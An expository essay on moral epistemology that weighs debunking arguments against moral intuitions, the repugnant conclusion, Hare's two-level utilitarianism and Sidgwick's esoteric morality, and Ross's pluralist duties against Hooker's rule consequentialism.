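### Judging that a factor is irrelevant

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 to Singer and others who use science to discredit intuitions. An experiment can show that distance affects people's judgments, but not that distance is morally irrelevant. That second claim comes from intuition, so the argument depends on the source of evidence it is supposed to discredit.

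This is a serious problem for anyone who wants science to replace intuition, but Huemer doesn't want that. The experiments are still useful, because a person who already thinks distance is irrelevant may not realize that it is affecting her judgment.

But Berker's point limits what Huemer's rules can achieve. Everyone agrees that the order in which someone reads two cases makes no difference to what is right, and McDonald and colleagues restrict their argument to factors like this one, which both sides consider irrelevant. Whether distance matters is more controversial. Deontologists and consequentialists disagree about whether the difference between a means and a side effect matters morally, so a consequentialist can't call it a distorting factor without assuming the conclusion.

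Judgments of irrelevance are also substantive claims about morality, so they don't qualify as formal intuitions. The judgment that the suffering of distant strangers matters as much as that of people nearby may owe something to a modern, cosmopolitan culture, and many societies would have rejected it. Huemer says to avoid intuitions that belong to our own culture, and applying this rule strictly might discredit the intuition that Singer and Unger use to reject other intuitions.

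### Whether the bias reaches abstract intuitions

Sharon Street went further in a 2006 paper. She argued that if evolution thoroughly contaminated our original value judgments, reflecting on them won't help, because we can assess some of them only in light of others. She compared this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

The first of Huemer's two replies is that agreement can be strong evidence even if most of the sources are wrong. For example, a detective interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two give the same licence number, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the shared number is almost certainly right. If licence numbers have six characters, each a letter or digit, the chance that any two of six people guessing at random would give the same wrong number is about one in 145 million.

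Moral intuitions are usually much weaker evidence of this sort. There are more than two billion possible licence numbers, but a verdict on an act has only two or three possible values, so two verdicts can easily agree by chance. Coincidence becomes unlikely only when a large set of verdicts fits one principle. The witnesses also had no chance to confer, whereas Street thinks that our intuitions share a source. If all six witnesses had seen the same misleading photograph, we could learn little about the car from their agreement. Huemer expects distorted intuitions to conflict with one another, but natural selection could produce distorted intuitions that fit together very well, since they would all promote survival and reproduction.

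The other reply is that evolution probably did not shape intuitions about abstract principles directly, because our distant ancestors did little abstract reasoning. But it may have shaped them indirectly. People who find it obvious that pleasure is good and pain is bad presumably think so partly because they like pleasure and dislike pain, and evolution easily explains these reactions. Since utilitarianism depends on a claim like this, Street's challenge applies to it as well as to common morality.

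The transitivity of "better than" is much less open to this suspicion. But Huemer acknowledges that formal intuitions can't generate a moral theory by themselves. In his summary, he suggests that a utilitarian could point out that the most reliable intuitions all fit utilitarianism and that each of its main rivals conflicts with at least one of them. However, transitivity also fits egoism and the principle that one ought to cause as much suffering as possible. To choose among these theories, we need more substantive intuitions, which are more likely to be distorted.

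### The repugnant conclusion

Abstract principles also conflict with one another. Derek Parfit showed how a few plausible principles lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

Huemer accepted this conclusion in his 2008 paper *In Defence of Repugnance*. Suppose that a life is worth living if its wellbeing is above 0, and compare three populations.

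| Population | People | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at level 100 | 100 million |
| B | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in B, all at 3 | 300 million |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A would be better off in B, and the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than B, because the same people have more total wellbeing, distributed equally. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Larger numbers would allow an even greater contrast between A and Z.

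Huemer's rules seem to favour accepting this result. He argues that the intuition against Z is suspect, partly because people are bad at grasping large numbers and partly because a reader with a good life may imagine having to swap it for a worse one. But transitivity is the only purely formal step. The step from A to B resembles a principle on Huemer's formal list, that adding something valuable without making anything worse is an improvement, but applying it assumes that an additional life at level 1 is valuable. The step from B to Z depends on a substantive view about how to distribute wellbeing.

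Some philosophers give up transitivity instead. Huemer discusses an example from Stuart Rachels, which begins with a year of ecstasy. Each later option lasts twice as long as the one before it but is slightly less intense, and the last is millions of years of barely noticeable pleasure. Most people think each option is better than the one before it, but few think the last is better than the first. Huemer keeps transitivity and concludes that at least one of these judgments is mistaken. Someone who trusted all of them would conclude that transitivity fails.

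The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that the difficulty does not depend on these three populations. He proved several theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that seem undemanding. One condition is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. Another is, roughly, that adding people whose lives are worth living is never worse than adding people who suffer terribly. We have to give up at least one of the conditions, and preferring abstract intuitions to concrete ones can't help us choose which, because the conditions are all abstract.

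In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists who work on population ethics published a joint statement agreeing that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding that conclusion should no longer be the field's central aim. They did not claim that the conclusion is true.

Arrhenius's theorems show that every ranking of populations violates some plausible condition, which is a reason not to reject a theory over one such violation. A systematizer might ask for the same tolerance when a simple theory allows the surgeon to kill his patient, but nobody has shown that every theory that forbids the killing has a comparable defect. Huemer's argument about the dials comes closest to showing this, and a deontologist can probably answer it by making one exception.

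## Two-level theories: intuitions as rules of thumb, not evidence

Huemer discounts distorted intuitions. Some utilitarians instead hold that people ought to feel horror at the surgeon's killing in the transplant case, and that parents ought to raise children who will feel it, but that the horror is not evidence that the killing would be wrong. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave this view its fullest statement in *Moral Thinking* (1981). On a two-level theory like his, people should live by ordinary moral rules, but the standard for judging those rules is a different basic principle.

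### Archangels and proles

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, explained the idea with two imaginary characters. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses, so it can compare the consequences of every available act and choose the one that is best on balance for the people affected. The prole can't reason like this even with plenty of time, and has to follow simple rules learned from other people. Hare called the archangel's reasoning "critical thinking" and the prole's "intuitive thinking". Real people can do some of each.

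Hare wanted people to rely mostly on rules for several reasons. People seldom have time to work out the consequences of what they do. They are also good at deceiving themselves, so a man who stops to calculate whether a lie would do more good than harm will probably decide that it would if it gets him out of trouble. And a person without settled habits would be like a driver who had to decide at every moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake.

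An invented example shows why an act utilitarian might favour a rule that sometimes forbids the best act. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a surgeon is convinced that secretly killing one patient would save five others. On 10 occasions the surgeon is right. On the other 990, the patient would die and nobody would be saved. Surgeons who act on their convictions save a net 40 lives on the first 10 occasions and lose 990 on the rest. A rule against killing patients does far better, although it forbids the best act 10 times. Here act utilitarianism is the criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and the rule is part of a decision procedure, a way for people to decide what to do. (Rule consequentialism goes further and makes the best set of rules the criterion of rightness.)

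The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the difference in terms of two kinds of utility. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes of people doing what it requires, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes of their intending to. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might have a higher observance utility than one that forbids all adultery, but a lower acceptance utility, because would-be adulterers would persuade themselves that the marriage was breaking up.

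In Hare's two-level theory, everyday rules have to be fairly simple, because otherwise people could not learn them or apply them to new situations. The principles an archangel uses can be as detailed as the situation requires. So "never kill an innocent person" may be short because human learning is limited, and Hare's reason for wanting simple rules doesn't show that the criterion of rightness is simple. But the two-level theory does let utilitarians keep a simple criterion, since they can adopt as many everyday rules as they need without adding a basic principle.

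Hare disliked calling these principles "rules of thumb", because a navigator can break a rule of thumb without qualms. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the guards about what was in it. He would be sure that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

Sidgwick held a similar view a century earlier. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that the rules of common-sense morality mostly promote happiness, and that utilitarianism can explain them and settle conflicts between them. He added that people need not always aim at universal happiness, even if it is the standard of right action. In *The point of view of the universe*, Bernard Williams (2009) calls impartiality the most important of the abstract intuitions on which Sidgwick's system rests.

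### Whether the horror is evidence

Critics of utilitarianism often use examples like that of a sheriff who executes an innocent man to prevent a mass lynching, and whom nobody will ever find out. Hare replied that our intuitions are sound because they give acceptable results in common cases, so it should not surprise us if they conflict with utilitarianism in uncommon ones. Applied to the surgeon, his reply becomes an argument about evidence:

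1. People do the most good if they have a firm disposition against killing innocent people.
2. So they learn to have one.
3. Anyone with this disposition would feel horror at the surgeon's act even if utilitarianism were true.
4. So the horror is hardly any evidence against utilitarianism.

Suppose the probability of feeling the horror is 0.95 if utilitarianism is true and 0.99 if Ross is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, so the horror favours Ross by only 1.04 to 1. It would take 17 independent intuitions of this kind to favour him by 2 to 1.

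This would change the earlier example, in which a single principle conflicted with two of ten judgments and the evidence favoured pluralism by 4.5 to 1. If people would have made those two judgments whatever the moral truth was, the two aren't evidence for either theory, and the other eight favour the single principle by 5.5 to 1. But a utilitarian who explains the conflicts this way also has to consider the judgments that agree with the principle. Parents also find it useful to teach children to condemn theft and cruelty, so those judgments may not be evidence either.

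The second step of the argument also needs a defence, because a disposition's usefulness does not explain why anyone has it. In Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), the philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that neither evolution nor history favours tendencies just because they benefit the whole community. Natural selection favours helping relatives and people who return the help, and societies develop conventions to manage conflicts of interest, sometimes on terms that suit one side better. The argument can still work, since these processes could also have produced a horror of killing whether or not utilitarianism is true. But utilitarians can then no longer be sure that the horror serves the general good.

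A bigger difficulty is that Ross would cite people's considered verdict, not just their horror. Hare would feel guilty about lying at the Berlin Wall even though he was sure the lie was right, so a trained feeling need not produce a matching judgment. Most people who think about the surgeon both feel horror and judge that he must not kill. If the horror were only a useful habit, one might expect more of them to separate the feeling from the judgment, as Hare did.

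Suppose the verdict has a 0.5 probability of surviving reflection if utilitarianism is true and 0.99 if Ross is right. Its survival then favours Ross by about 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real figures, and a utilitarian could answer that a disposition strong enough to resist temptation will usually resist reflection too. Hare joked that critics could get well-brought-up people to gang up on utilitarians as long as something kept those people from deep philosophical thought, but Ross had thought deeply about promises and kept his conviction.

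### Heuristics and camera settings

In psychology, a heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer but sometimes fails in a predictable way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, argues that people also use moral heuristics, and that these lead to moral errors. He was replying to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who emphasizes how well heuristics work. The two could agree about the surgeon, since a shortcut can work very well overall and still fail in a rare case.

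One of the clearest examples is an experiment Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants chose between two equally expensive cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk. When the choice was simply between risks of 2% and 1.01%, people chose the lower one. They may have been following a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense when choosing babysitters or security guards but not when choosing airbags.

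The participants presumably wanted to stay alive, so their choice was a mistake by their own standards. In *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics*, also from 2005, Sunstein says we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. That seems right about airbags, but calling the transplant verdict an error requires a contentious view. So he does not try to show that common morality is a set of shortcuts for maximizing happiness, and he recognizes that a deontologist could call utilitarianism a heuristic in return.

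Kahneman and Sunstein (2005), in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, attribute indignation to a fast, intuitive system that a slower, reflective one may override. The neuroscientist Joshua Greene draws a similar distinction between automatic and manual modes of moral thinking, which Kenan Malik discusses in *The Moral Camera*. A camera's automatic settings work quickly and well for ordinary scenes, but a photographer needs the manual mode for unusual ones. Greene thinks that automatic reactions tend to support deontological verdicts and slower reasoning tends to support consequentialist ones. He thinks we should rely on slower reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

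In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Cases like pushing a man off a footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than cases like diverting a trolley. In a later experiment, a distracting task slowed people down when they approved of sacrificing one person to save several, but not when they disapproved. Other researchers reported in 2007 that patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion approved of such sacrifices unusually often.

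Critics dispute both the data and the interpretation. A 2009 reanalysis traced a difference in response times in the first study to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act. Other studies found that people who approve of pushing the man are not especially concerned about strangers in general, so their approval may not reflect utilitarian reasoning. Even if Greene is right about the psychology, slow reasoning is only as good as the moral premises it starts from. Berker's objection to Singer applies to any attempt to choose those premises using brain scans.

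### Where a good rule stops working

If a rule usually gives the right answer, its verdicts are evidence. Hare supposes that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. It is then rational to wear one every time, even though an unconscious driver without one might be thrown clear of a burning car. Similarly, if a rule against killing innocent people is right in 95% of cases, the fact that it forbids an act is usually strong evidence that the act is wrong. A utilitarian who sets aside the rule's verdict in the transplant case has to show that the rule is unreliable in cases of that kind.

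Pointing out that the case is unusual is not enough to dismiss the rule's answer. Suppose the rule is wrong in 5% of all cases, and all its mistakes are in unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 20% of the total, the rule is still right in 75% of them. If they make up only 10%, it is right in half of them, which is no better than chance.

Utilitarians can do better by asking why the rule is useful. It guards against surgeons who misjudge the odds, forget how much hospitals depend on trust, or talk themselves into a murder that suits them. The transplant case rules out these dangers by stipulation, so the rule's usefulness gives us no reason to trust it there. Someone could have identified this limit on the rule before hearing about the surgeon. Ross's promise seems to fall outside the limit too, since in real life nobody knows that breaking a promise would produce exactly one more unit of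 good.

But where the rule stops applying depends on what it is for. A Kantian refuses to kill the healthy man because other people have no right to use him, and that reason is just as strong when nobody will find out. The stipulations therefore make the rule inapplicable only if its whole point is usefulness, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Hare's appeal to language

A deontologist can also make this argument about the intuitions that support utilitarianism. If Kant is right, it would still be useful for people to habitually ask which act would help the most, since they have a duty to help others and can usually do so without violating any other duty. That habit might make it seem obvious to them that one should save five people at the cost of one, even in cases where one shouldn't. The intuition would then be almost as probable on Kant's theory as on the utilitarian's.

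Sidgwick would have to explain why his own abstract intuitions escape this treatment. Hare thought he could avoid the problem by not relying on moral intuitions at all. In *Essays on bioethics* (1999), he calls it "quite futile" to settle questions about abortion by consulting the intuitions that people happen to have acquired from their upbringing, when the question is which intuitions they ought to have. He relied instead on linguistic intuitions about the word "ought". His argument runs roughly as follows:

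1. To say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it.
2. A person who prescribes an act in one situation must prescribe it in every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which she has someone else's place.
3. If she fully understands what it is like to be in that person's place, she will want what that person wants for the case in which she is there, and just as strongly.
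4. So she must give everyone's preferences equal weight and prescribe whatever satisfies them best overall.

The surgeon would have to imagine being each of the six people in turn. If they all want equally strongly to live, the preferences of five outweigh the preference of one, and he ought to kill one person to save the other five. If the argument worked, utilitarianism would follow from the meaning of "ought", and no explanation of moral intuitions could undermine it.

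In Frey's collection, Mackie attacked the last step of Hare's argument. Someone who imagines living all six lives might want each of them to go tolerably well, and not care only about the total. Mackie compared this to a young man choosing a plan of life, who might refuse a long period of misery even if great happiness at other times made up for it. Hare answered that if the young man refuses, he must think the happiness doesn't really make up for the misery. Hare also thought that giving equal weight to equal preferences is fair to everyone, just as a judge who listens to both parties is fair. But a judge can be fair to six people without always deciding in favour of the largest group, so the comparison does not show that the surgeon must add up the five preferences.

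Mackie also asked why the meaning of an existing word should limit how we think. Hare's fallback was to invent a language in which "ought" has the properties he described, then argue that people would benefit from using it. Hare said that parents who cared only about their child's interests would teach the child moral habits, because the easiest way to seem upright is to be upright. Mackie replied that this supports the habits but not the utilitarian reasoning supposed to underlie them. A parent could teach honesty for the child's sake without having any reason to use utilitarian calculation when ordinary rules conflict or don't cover the case, as Hare says happens in strange cases like the surgeon's.

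### Williams's objections

Williams's best-known attack on utilitarianism appeared in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In one of its examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen innocent men by shooting a twentieth. Hare answered that decent people would shrink from shooting, and that utilitarians have good reason to bring people up that way. But according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Williams's complaint was that utilitarians must give their own commitments no more weight than anyone else's, and that someone who did this would not really have commitments. On this reading, he was not claiming that utilitarianism necessarily gives the wrong answer about Jim.

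Williams later extended the complaint to two-level theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his objection that moral dispositions are "a way of seeing the situation", which nobody can combine with seeing them as mere means to satisfying preferences. A surgeon might find it unthinkable to kill a patient while believing that this attitude is merely useful for surgeons to have. When she is tempted to kill, that belief gives her reason to wonder whether this is one of the 10 occasions in 1,000 when killing would be best.

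Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training all at once. The encyclopedia accepts this for rules of thumb, but Hare had denied that moral principles are rules of thumb. A commander who divides his forces for a good reason needn't feel guilty about breaking the principle of concentrating them. Hare could more plausibly say that people should do their critical thinking at leisure and keep to their rules under pressure. If some people can't do this, utilitarianism would be a bad theory for them to believe, but it could still be the correct criterion of rightness.

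That possibility leads to Williams's other objection. If believing utilitarianism makes most people behave worse, then utilitarians have a reason to hide it from them. Sidgwick accepted this. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion itself fairly quiet. Williams described the result as an esoteric morality and called it "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the outlook of colonial governors.

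Hare rejected the division into rulers and ruled. He said that everyone is partly archangel and partly prole, and that people who trust their own critical thinking too much risk becoming fallen archangels. He still allowed people to take their principles from others they trust to do the critical thinking. Relying on experts is not sinister in itself, since patients rely on doctors. But a doctor can usually explain a treatment without stopping it from working, while Sidgwick's utilitarian may have to conceal the reasons for a rule to keep people obeying it.

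Most people would object to living under rules whose real purpose someone had hidden from them. A two-level theorist can explain away that objection too, by saying that societies do better when people distrust secretive elites. It is then hard to think of a moral intuition that could count against utilitarianism. But utilitarians who use the explanation this freely can't cite the intuition that suffering is bad, or that everyone's suffering matters equally, as support for their own theory. That leaves them with little other support for it unless Hare's argument about "ought" succeeds.

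## Whether a theory with many basic duties is defective

Two-level theorists keep a single basic principle by denying that contrary intuitions are evidence against it. Ross mostly trusted those intuitions and accepted several basic duties. His critics reply that a list of duties is hardly a theory, and some of their objections would apply even if the list agreed with every considered judgment.

### Seven duties and a road accident

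Ross called the items on his list "prima facie duties", but apologized for the phrase because it suggests duties that may be illusory. Many philosophers now call them pro tanto duties. A pro tanto duty always counts in favour of an act, but other duties can outweigh it, and what someone actually ought to do depends on all the duties that apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a version of Ross's example. A woman trained in first aid has promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way she comes across an accident. She can keep the victims alive until the paramedics arrive, but only by missing the meeting. The table lists Ross's seven duties and how each bears on her choice.

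| Duty | What gives rise to it | Bearing on her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implied | Favours meeting her friend |
| Reparation | A wrong she has done | None, unless she caused the accident |
| Gratitude | Help she has received | None, unless a victim once helped her |
| Justice | Happiness that is out of proportion to merit | None |
| Beneficence | Her ability to make others better off | Strongly favours helping the victims |
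| Self-improvement | Her ability to become wiser or more virtuous | None |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that an act would injure someone | None, since she would not be injuring anyone |

Ross thought she should help the victims. A utilitarian would agree, but for a different reason. Suppose keeping the promise would produce *K* units of good and breaking it would produce *B*. A utilitarian would say she should break it whenever *B* is greater than *K*, while Ross would say she should break it only if *B* − *K* is greater than *W*, the weight of the promise itself. If coffee is worth 10 units, helping is worth 500 and *W* is 60, she should help, because 490 is more than 60. In Ross's case of 1,001 units against 1,000, the difference is 1, so any promise with a weight above 1 still binds.

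These numbers only show how the theory works. Ross assumed there are definite amounts of good, but he didn't think anyone could measure them exactly, and he gave no formula for *W*. He compared duties to the gravitational forces on a body, each of which pulls in its own direction while the body's movement depends on all of them. But physicists have a rule for adding forces, and Ross thought there was no such rule for duties. He thought deciding what to do was more like judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. He considered the general duties self-evident, but thought a verdict on a particular act was never more than a probable opinion.

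A duty that is outweighed still matters. Ross thought that someone in the woman's position would feel compunction, though not shame, and would have a duty to make up somehow to her friend for breaking the promise. A utilitarian could also recommend an apology, but only if it would do some good.

### Whether the duties are an unconnected heap

In 1931, the philosopher H. W. B. Joseph criticized views like Ross's, objecting that "our obligations are not a heap of unrelated obligations". Ross appears to offer no reason why gratitude is on his list of basic duties and revenge is not.

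McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, replies that Ross does systematize common morality, since he derives many everyday duties from a few basic ones. For example, Ross thought that lying is wrong because it usually injures someone and because it breaks the implicit promise people make, when they enter a conversation, to say what they think. This also explains some exceptions. In the card game Cheat, players have to lie, so nobody has promised to be truthful and nobody gets hurt. McNaughton concludes that on Ross's account, lying in the game is not even pro tanto wrong.

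People who disagree over the list of duties can argue about the derivations. They can try to remove a duty by showing that it follows from the others, as Ross did when he brought justice and self-improvement under beneficence and ended up with five. To add a duty, they have to find a consideration that the existing ones don't cover.

McNaughton compares the remaining five duties to the axioms of Euclid's geometry. Nobody says that Euclid failed to produce a system because he had five axioms instead of one. The history of geometry also gives a reason to doubt that a list must be reducible. Mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to derive Euclid's fifth axiom from the other four, but it turned out to be independent of them. The comparison is imperfect because Ross's duties often conflict, while Euclid's axioms never do.

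Some philosophers have looked for a connection between the basic duties that would not reduce them to one. Ross sorted several of them by whether they arise from one's own past acts or other people's. McNaughton doesn't think this accounts for much. It leaves out the duty not to injure people, and it doesn't explain why we should repay kindness but not cruelty. Ross also stressed that duties arise from relations between people, such as debtor and creditor or friend and friend. But my only relation to a stranger I could help is that I could help them, which is hardly a personal relationship.

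Gaut (1999), in *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism*, suggests that a general procedure for justifying principles, perhaps reflective equilibrium, could tie them together without any further moral principle. This would help explain why we are justified in believing in each duty, but a critic who calls the list a heap may want to know why these things are duties at all. If a procedure explained this too, as Kant thought his test of universal law did, it would start to look like a single basic principle. McNaughton raises a similar doubt about whether duties derived from one theoretical base would remain distinct.

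David Phillips makes a more ambitious proposal in a 2019 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. He points out that fidelity, reparation and gratitude all involve doing good to particular people. On his interpretation, everyone has a reason to do good to anyone, and a past promise, wrong or favour makes that reason stronger. For example, I have more reason to benefit someone who once helped me than to give the same benefit to a stranger. This makes Ross's theory much more unified, but the duty not to injure people doesn't fit this account, so Phillips drops it as a basic duty and treats injuring someone as a distinctive kind of evil. Many of Ross's followers would find that unacceptable, because if injuries are simply evils to weigh against others, it is hard to see why one may not commit one murder to prevent two.

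Ross's theory is also tidier than it looks if we count its concepts. Hurka (2014) points out in *Common Themes* that Ross and other British moral philosophers of the period used very few basic normative concepts. Sidgwick had one, "ought", and Ross generally had two, "ought" and "good". So Ross's several duties are all duties in the same sense.

The critic can still ask why there are five basic duties and not one, but a monist has to leave something unexplained too. A utilitarian who takes as basic the principle that we should produce the most good can't derive it from anything deeper. Ross thought that basic principles of duty, like mathematical axioms, neither have nor need a proof. Five unexplained principles are worse than one only if there is some reason to expect a single principle, such as Zhao's argument that so many duties would otherwise be a coincidence.

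### Whether it matters that the duties have no ranking

Rawls called a view like Ross's "half a conception". He thought that if we have several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them, rational discussion ends when they conflict. He called this the priority problem.

Ross answered that his main opponents had the same problem. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood 2015) distinguishes pluralism about basic obligations from pluralism about what is good. Moore thought that we have only one basic duty but that many different things are good. Under Moore's principle, someone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure should choose whichever is better, and she has to judge for herself which that is. Ross didn't see how this improved on judging which of two duties is more urgent. Moore had warned philosophers against searching for unity "at the expense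 of truth" when he defended his long list of goods.

A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good, doesn't have to compare pleasure with knowledge, but still has to compare intense pleasures with long ones. Ross added that an act affects people's pleasure in so many ways that hedonism doesn't provide a test anyone could easily apply. He admitted that he had aimed these points at particular opponents. They show that most moral theories require weighing, which is a good reply to Moore but doesn't make weighing any easier.

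Rawls avoided much of the weighing in his theory of justice by giving his principle about basic rights absolute priority over his principle about distributing benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests Ross could reply that this ranking would forbid a trivial violation of someone's rights even if the violation enormously benefited the worst-off people. A strict order of priority resolves every conflict between principles, but it can give the wrong answer.

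McNaughton thinks Ross's theory gives more guidance than Rawls allowed. Some of that guidance comes from the duties being distinct. For example, we think it wrong to kill one person to save another. The good and the harm roughly cancel out, so the duty not to injure people settles the question, even if it isn't an especially weighty kind of duty. But Ross also thought that some duties are weightier by nature. McNaughton suggests interpreting this by ranking the instances of each duty from trivial to grave. A fairly minor promise would then be outweighed only by a fairly large benefit, and a sufficiently solemn one might not be outweighed by any benefit. McNaughton finds that implausible for promises but more attractive for grave injuries. Perhaps no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child, even though the duty not to injure people can usually be outweighed.

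Ross said that we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive, but in the transplant case the surgeon would kill one to save five. Ross also allowed that doing harm can be right if the good very substantially outweighs it. If the duty not to kill has a finite weight, it might outweigh the net gain of four lives but not a gain of four thousand, and Ross offered no way to calculate where the line falls. If McNaughton's stronger interpretation is correct, no number of patients would be enough. Ross's list of seven duties is compatible with either view, so a pluralist who rejects the killing is also relying on a judgment about weight.

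### Disagreements that the list doesn't settle

Critics also say that pluralists have nothing to offer when people's intuitions about a new or controversial case conflict. Gaut's paper replies mainly to Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule consequentialism. One of the paper's examples is voluntary euthanasia. Suppose someone argues that a doctor may not end a willing patient's life because there is a duty not to injure people physically. Gaut answers that uncontroversial cases show there is no duty in that simple form. One such case might be a surgeon removing a gangrenous leg at the patient's request. Euthanasia could still be wrong for some other reason, but its opponent has to find that reason.

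This is progress, and neither side needed a theory with only one basic principle to make it. They did need to agree about some cases. If two people accept the same duties and disagree only about how much weight a promise has, comparing cases may not bring them to agree, because they will also weigh the promise differently in each new case.

Monists don't necessarily do better. Two utilitarians may disagree about legalizing euthanasia because one expects it to put pressure on vulnerable patients and the other doesn't. They at least know what evidence would settle the matter, which helps if they can get that evidence. Gaut thinks pluralists can also adopt a rival's sole criterion of rightness as one criterion among many. That gives pluralists more to say about a new case, but it also makes pluralism more flexible, so the verdicts it fits are weaker evidence for it.

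### Hooker's single principle

Hooker's own theory is meant to provide what Ross's critics find missing. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he proposed a version of rule consequentialism on which, roughly, an act is wrong if and only if it violates the ideal code of rules. The ideal code is the one that would have the best expected consequences for wellbeing, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. Those consequences include the burdens of teaching people the code.

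This principle yields duties much like Ross's. If people learned to break their promises for a single extra unit of good, nobody could rely on a promise, so the best code would require people to keep theirs in such cases. It would also forbid surgeons from killing patients for their organs, since hospitals depend on trust. That rule applies even in the rare case where a killing would do more good and remain secret, because the principle evaluates the code and not the individual act. For the same reason, the promise must be kept in an example Ross used against utilitarians, in which two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise that nobody else will ever hear of.

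Hooker argues for his theory by reflective equilibrium. He thinks we should prefer it to Ross's list of duties if it fits our considered judgments just as well and also explains those duties by one principle. Unlike many systematizers, he doesn't ask anyone to give up a firm judgment for the sake of unity. In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) reports an exchange in which Alan Thomas, a pluralist, says it would be a surprising contingency if all our ethical beliefs stemmed from one principle. Hooker agrees that this is surprising but thinks it is true.

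The fit may not be that good. Gaut imagines that the next generation is unusually wicked. It might then be best to teach them a code that prohibits only heinous acts, since they would ignore anything stricter. Hooker's principle would then imply that only those acts are wrong for us, even though we had not changed. Gaut accepts that Hooker could revise the details to avoid this. But the principle already includes clauses about new generations, overwhelming majorities and the worst off, and each revision would make it longer. Each would also make it harder to see the principle as a discovery about what unites our duties rather than a formula adjusted to reproduce them.

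### The idle wheel

Thomas also objects that, even if the fit were perfect, we would already have the verdicts of Ross's list without Hooker's principle if Hooker recommends it because it agrees with them. If the principle had implied that the surgeon may kill his patient, Hooker would have counted this against the principle and still held that the surgeon may not. The principle therefore has no effect on which verdicts we accept.

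Ross would probably have agreed. He argued that even if right acts always produced the most good, this would not show that producing the most good is what makes them right. Similarly, breaking a promise might be wrong in itself and also be something the best code forbids.

Brand-Ballard defends Hooker by pointing out that particularists could make the same complaint about pluralists. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, thinks that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. Someone who could already judge each case correctly would seem to have no use for Ross's principle that promises bind. Ross is especially vulnerable to this complaint because he thought that people recognize that they should keep particular promises before they grasp the general duty. Pluralists who reject particularism therefore have to claim that general principles are worth having for some reason besides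 giving correct verdicts. Brand-Ballard concludes that it is awkward for these pluralists to dismiss Hooker's principle for not changing any verdicts.

Hooker thinks a single principle has practical advantages, mainly when people ask whether their basic duties support a more specific duty. Suppose someone wonders whether she must obey the laws of a country that educated her but now has a very bad government. On McNaughton's account of Ross, the duty to obey comes from gratitude, an implied promise and the general good. Here gratitude counts in favour of obeying, the general good may count against it, and it is unclear whether she ever promised anything. A follower of Ross has to weigh these considerations against one another, while a follower of Hooker only has to ask whether the best code would require obedience to governments of that kind.

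That question is simpler to state but may not be easier to answer. Ross pointed out that nobody can trace the effects of a single act very far into the future. Comparing the effects of entire moral codes over several generations is harder still. Its simplicity is an advantage only if people can estimate those effects better than they can weigh gratitude against the general good.

Brand-Ballard also mentions an analogy with science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks it would be odd if general principles became unreliable at exactly the point where we can no longer observe things. In the same way, we might trust a principle that fits the clear moral cases to guide us in unclear ones. But more than one principle may fit the clear cases. Scanlon's contractualism might fit them about as well as Hooker's theory and yet disagree with it about euthanasia or bad governments, so we couldn't use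 the clear cases to decide which of the two to follow.

The comparison with particularism shows that a principle can be useful without changing any verdicts. But pluralists can still say that their principles do something Hooker's doesn't. "I promised" is the reason an ordinary person would give for meeting her friend, and hardly anyone would say that the best code for future generations requires it. (Dancy can simply agree with Thomas about Hooker and go on to say the same about Ross. Whether anyone could learn moral concepts that followed no pattern at all is another matter.)

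### What would make the list false

A theory can be hard to use and still be true. If duties conflict and have no fixed ranking, a theory that ranked them would be easier to use than Ross's but less accurate. The lack of a quick way to settle disputes about euthanasia is also not evidence against several basic duties, since people disagree about the consequences that matter to utilitarians too. If Ross's list is a heap of unconnected duties, that is evidence against it only if there is some reason to expect morality to be unified, and the reasons examined so far have mostly been weak or dependent on disputed assumptions.

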